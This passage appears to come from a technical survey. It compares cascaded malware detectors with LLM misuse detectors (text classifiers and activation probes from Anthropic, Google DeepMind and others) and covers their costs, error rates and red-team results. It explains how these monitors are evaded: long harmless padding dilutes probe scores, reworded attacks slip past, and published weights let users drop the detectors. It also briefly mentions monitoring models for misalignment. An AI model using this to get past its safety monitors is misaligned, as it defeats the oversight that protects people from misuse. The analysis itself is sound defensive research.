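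Looking only one step ahead can fail when a feature is useful only in combination with others. *AFABench* (Schütz, Wu and colleagues, 2025) includes a constructed problem where one feature indicates which group of other features to examine but contains no information about the label alone. With five groups, a one-step rule needs about 8.9 features on average to classify an input correctly, while the best strategy needs 3.25. The identity of a packer could be such a feature in malware detection, since Aghakhani and colleagues found that the same measurement can suggest malware for one packer and benign software for another.

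Planning ahead was less useful on real data. Schütz and colleagues found that one-step rules were often among the best methods, while reinforcement learning was often unstable during training. On some datasets, using one fixed set of features worked about as well as choosing features separately for each input.

*Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (Meng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) avoids reinforcement learning in another way. During training, the method uses the correct label and the hidden features to rank possible acquisitions by how much each would improve the prediction. A network then learns to imitate the ranking without seeing this information. On data from brain tumour patients, the method achieved 90% of the possible gain in accuracy for less than a quarter of the cost.

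This method cannot stop early. Meng and colleagues argue that it doesn't need to, because each input has its own budget and unused budget from one input cannot be used on another. But malware detectors usually share sandboxes across files, so stopping early on an easy file frees sandbox time for a harder one.

None of these three newer studies tested its method on malware or against attackers. A method that collects features according to their expected value has the same weakness as OBELISK with a large δ. An attacker who makes the cheap features look harmless can stop the detector from collecting the expensive ones.

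### When a feature cannot be collected

Researchers often discard files that they cannot analyse, which can make even static features look better than they are. In the main UCLouvain test, every file had to have all four kinds of feature. When Bettaieb and colleagues put back the files that had failed only in the sandbox, the F1 score of the static list fell from 0.997 to 0.923. Two malware families had never run in the sandbox, so the researchers had also removed them from the training data. The static model therefore could not learn them, although the researchers could extract static features from their files.

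A working detector has to give some verdict on every file. The SLIFER study compared two policies for files the system could not finish analysing.

| Test collection | Failures count as benign: TPR | FPR | Failures count as malicious: TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94% | 4.1% | 97% | 38% |
| Second | 89% | 6.4% | 96% | 26% |

Ponte and colleagues recommend treating failures as benign, and the rates from the second collection support this. At those rates, if 100 of 10,000 files were malicious, treating failures as malicious would catch 7 more malicious files but raise about 1,940 more false alarms.

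Letting these files through gives attackers an opening. In one test of altered malware, SLIFER caught 86% when failures counted as benign and 93% when they counted as malicious, so 7% got through only because the analysis failed. The alterations caused few new failures. Before the files were altered, the emulator had already failed on about a third of them, but the static stage had caught those files.

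The best way to handle a file when analysis fails also depends on the cascade. In SLIFER, a file reaches the emulator only if the static stage has not flagged it, so treating the file as benign when emulation fails amounts to accepting the static verdict. In a cascade with two thresholds, a file with a 95% chance of being malicious may also go to the last stage. Treating that file as benign after a failure would ignore strong evidence that it is malicious.

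One alternative is to use the static estimate with an ordinary threshold. Flagging the file has the lower expected cost if

*p* × cost of a miss > (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm.

If a false alarm is nine times as bad as a miss, the detector should flag any file whose analysis failed and whose estimated probability of being malicious, *p*, is above 90%. The developer should check these estimates on files whose analysis failed, since analysis may fail more often on malicious files than on benign ones, or the reverse. Neither OBELISK nor SLIFER tested this policy.

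Static extraction can fail too. It failed for 5.4% of the files in SLIFER's first collection, and treating those files as malicious would have raised the static model's false positive rate from 0.4% to 12%. SLIFER therefore also includes a neural network that reads raw bytes and can score files the parser cannot read.

A sandbox run can also finish without errors and still miss the harmful behaviour. *Don't Trust Us* (2026) describes an Android detector that defers uncertain apps to a commercial sandbox. When 50 of these apps, all malicious, ran without user interaction, the sandbox labelled 7 malicious and 4 suspicious, and found no threat in the other 39. A cascade that treated "no threat" as final would have passed most of this malware, even though its static stage had flagged the apps for further analysis.

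## Detectors that screen language models for misuse

Some users ask large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, for help breaking into computers or making chemical weapons. Developers train the models to refuse, but the training sometimes fails, so they also run detectors on the conversations. As in malware detection, nearly all inputs are harmless, and a slow detector may flag the harmful ones too late to prevent harm.

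### Text and activations

A detector can use the text of the conversation as its features. This kind of detector, a text classifier, is usually a second language model that classifies the text as harmful or not. Developers either train it on labelled examples or give it a written policy to apply.

The other source of features is the model's internal activity. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them through a series of layers. For each token, every layer produces a list of several thousand numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers. The simplest kind, a linear probe, gives each token the score

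*s* = *w* · *a* + *b*,

where *a* is the list of activations and training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. DREBIN scores Android apps with the same kind of weighted sum, but its features are items such as permissions, which a person can understand. A single activation usually has no obvious meaning.

Text is roughly like a static feature, and activations are like behavioural features because they exist only when the model runs. In malware detection, behavioural features take more work to collect than static ones because they need a sandbox run that would not otherwise happen. With language models the order is reversed, because the model has to run anyway to answer the user. Collecting its activations adds almost no computation, while a text classifier has to process the conversation again.

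Anyone who handles the conversation, including a company that builds a product on another company's model, can run a text classifier on it, but only whoever runs the model can collect its activations.

### What each costs to run

Anthropic's first system used one text classifier for requests and another for replies. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 real conversations. Anthropic says that using its Claude 3.5 Haiku model to screen the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds a similar cost, about 25%.

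Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, estimate the cost of a linear probe that reads 46 layers with 4,096 activations each. It needs

2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000

arithmetic operations per token. A small text classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations, roughly 21,000 times as many.

In practice, a probe takes more computing power and time than this suggests. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) added a probe to Beam, a language model from their company, Reflection AI. They ran Beam on four graphics processors for 64 simultaneous users and held back each token of the reply until the probe had scored it. When the probe shared one of the processors, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. When the probe had a fifth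 processor to itself, output fell by only 0.6%, but output per processor fell by about 20% because the system used five processors instead of four.

### Why Anthropic combines a probe with a text classifier

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems for blocking requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They paid testers to look for ways past each system. They counted an attack as a serious failure if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

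| System | Computing cost, relative to the first system | Serious failures found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for requests and replies | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One text classifier that reads both together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
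| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The last two systems are cascades, so the earlier formula gives their costs. If the larger text classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, the small one costs about a third of a unit and forwards about 10% of traffic to the larger one, for a total of 0.43. The probe costs almost nothing and forwards 5.5%, so its cascade costs about 0.055, one-eighth as much as the first. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers* puts the added cost at about 1% of the cost of running the model.

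The probe forwards 110 times as many exchanges as the whole system refuses, so it would refuse too many harmless requests if it blocked everything it forwards. A stricter threshold would reduce false refusals but miss more attacks. On about 7,000 recorded exchanges from testers, the probe alone did almost as well as the larger text classifier, but it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

The text classifier also provides different information from the probe. Cunningham and colleagues found that the two text classifiers' scores agreed more closely with each other than the probe's scores did with the larger text classifier's. A probe and a text classifier can therefore correct more of each other's mistakes than two text classifiers can. For forwarded exchanges, the system uses a weighted sum of the two scores, with a weight of 0.55 for the probe and 0.45 for the text classifier.

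The evidence that the probe reduces computation is stronger than the evidence that it improves robustness. Testers found one serious failure in 198,000 attempts. At the failure rate of the cascade without a probe, they would have found 1.7, so the difference could easily be luck. The refusal rate is also slightly higher with the probe than without it. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's 0.05% with the original 0.38%, but their updated version of the first system already refused only 0.073%. They measured the final system's rate by scoring a month of real traffic without blocking any of it. Some of the requests it would have refused may have been real misuse, so false refusals would make up at most 0.05% of traffic.

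### Probes trained on short inputs

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that researchers at Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and conversations, then tested them on requests accompanied by large amounts of code. The harmless long inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

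| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Probe selected for further work | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
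| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as a text classifier | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |

Averaging a probe's scores across tokens fails when harmless tokens far outnumber harmful ones. Suppose a probe flags any input with an average score above 0. It would flag a harmful request of 100 tokens that score 4 each. Adding 900,000 tokens of ordinary code that score −1 each lowers the average to about −0.999, so the probe no longer flags the input. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but this many harmless tokens can still outweigh the request.

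Using the highest score instead creates the opposite problem, false alarms on long inputs. If a harmless stretch of ten tokens has a one-in-a-million chance of a high score, an input with 90,000 such stretches has about a 9% chance of a false alarm. The selected probe reduces this risk by taking a weighted average over each stretch of ten tokens and using the highest average.

Kramár and colleagues trained the selected probe only on short inputs. Training an attention probe on long inputs gave similar results but cost 22 times as much. The selected probe's results may be slightly optimistic, because they chose it after comparing the probes on the test data. It also did not handle every kind of shift well. In multi-turn conversations, it missed 26.3% of attacks, compared with 13.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though Flash raised more false alarms on harmless multi-turn security conversations (19.7%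 against 11.5%).

Like Anthropic, they combined the two sources of features. Their cascade has two thresholds, like OBELISK's, and a text classifier checks the inputs that the probe scores between them. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the text classifier, the cascade had a lower overall error than Flash alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Overall error here weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. It was lowest when the probe forwarded about 8% of inputs. The uncertainty ranges mostly overlap, so the saving is clearer than the gain in accuracy.

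OpenAI uses the same order for a different purpose, monitoring its own models' behaviour. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes followed by a model-based reviewer.

### A probe trained on long sessions

Alfano and colleagues trained their probe on long inputs from the start. They used 52,387 sessions, many of them with a model working as an agent, using tools and writing code over many steps. The longest session had about 221,000 tokens. A language model divided each session into chunks, such as one request or one action, and labelled more than a million chunks by answering a series of policy questions. The probe has about 350,000 parameters and updates a small memory at each token, so its score can also reflect earlier parts of the session.

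The table compares it with three general-purpose language models used as text classifiers. The researchers set each threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in separate validation data.

| Detector | Harmful chunks caught | Harmless chunks flagged | Harmful sessions caught | Harmless sessions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | 93.1% | 10.8% | 94.1% | 5.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 72.7% | 7.2% | 92.6% | 5.9% |
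| GLM-5.3 Flash | 60.6% | 5.1% | 90.7% | 5.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 52.0% | 3.5% | 85.8% | 4.8% |

The probe leads Kimi K3 by about 20 percentage points for chunks but only 1.5 for sessions. Its main advantage is therefore finding where the harm occurs, which matters if the operator wants to block one action and let the rest of the session continue. At a stricter setting, meant to flag 1% of harmless sessions, the probe caught 80.2% of harmful sessions and Kimi K3 caught 64.9%.

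This does not establish that activations are more informative than text, because the probe was trained on a million labels from the same process that labelled the test data, while the text classifiers had only a written policy and one attempt at each chunk. In Anthropic's comparison, the text classifiers were trained for the task, and the larger one did slightly better than the probe.

The probe's false alarm rate varied with the source of the data. At the 5% setting, it flagged 2.5% of harmless sessions from the researchers' synthetic data and 6.9% of those from real use. On a separate collection of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, it flagged 18 (0.56%). Kimi K3 flagged one of these sessions, though it judged whole sessions instead of scoring them continuously.

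The probe, which was trained on long sessions, did worse on isolated requests than all three text classifiers when Alfano and colleagues compared the detectors across false positive rates below 10%. At the 1% setting, the probe caught 67.6% of 1,000 harmful requests and flagged 2.0% of 750 harmless security questions. Kimi K3 caught 57.6% and flagged one harmless question (0.13%).

### Replacing the underlying model

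A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on. Another model may have a different number of activations per layer, and even if the number is the same, the probe's weights won't suit its activations. For each new model, the developer has to collect new activations, train a new probe and set new thresholds. For Beam, this meant running about 2.1 billion tokens of recorded training sessions through the model, including sessions produced by other models.

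The labels are reusable because they describe the text. But a new model may reply or use tools differently, so old sessions may not represent its behaviour well. Retraining on those sessions alone would risk the same mismatch as training on old malware.

A text classifier can screen the new model immediately because the new model still reads and writes ordinary text, but the developer needs to check the classifier's error rates on the new model's replies. Cunningham and colleagues used probes on Claude Sonnet 4 in their experiments and on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the final system. In both cases they paired the probes with text classifiers built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

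### How far the comparison with malware holds

Misuse detectors have the same reason to use a cascade as malware detectors, and they also lose accuracy when the inputs change. The linear probe missed 99.1% of long attacks, much as malware detectors trained in sandboxes failed on users' computers.

Users can also adapt. Kramár and colleagues' selected probe missed 42.5% of attacks reworded to avoid detection, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 20.7%. Alfano and colleagues report a more encouraging result from recorded attacks on Beam, but the attacker had received no feedback from their probe, so the experiment did not test adaptation. Without the probe, 8.27% of attempts succeeded, while only 0.56% both succeeded and escaped it. The probe still missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 harmful tasks.

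Malware detectors and activation probes differ in who controls feature collection. Malware can hide its behaviour from a sandbox, but a language model's user can't withhold activations, because the model has to process the request to answer it. The operator can also train the probe on activations from the same model that serves users, which avoids the difference between sandbox and endpoint that malware detectors face. But the user still chooses the text that determines the activations, so these features can be brittle even though they are easy for the operator to collect.

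The operator loses this control when a developer publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run it, because users can then run a copy without the probe and the text classifier. The developer therefore has to act before release. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it published that model's weights.
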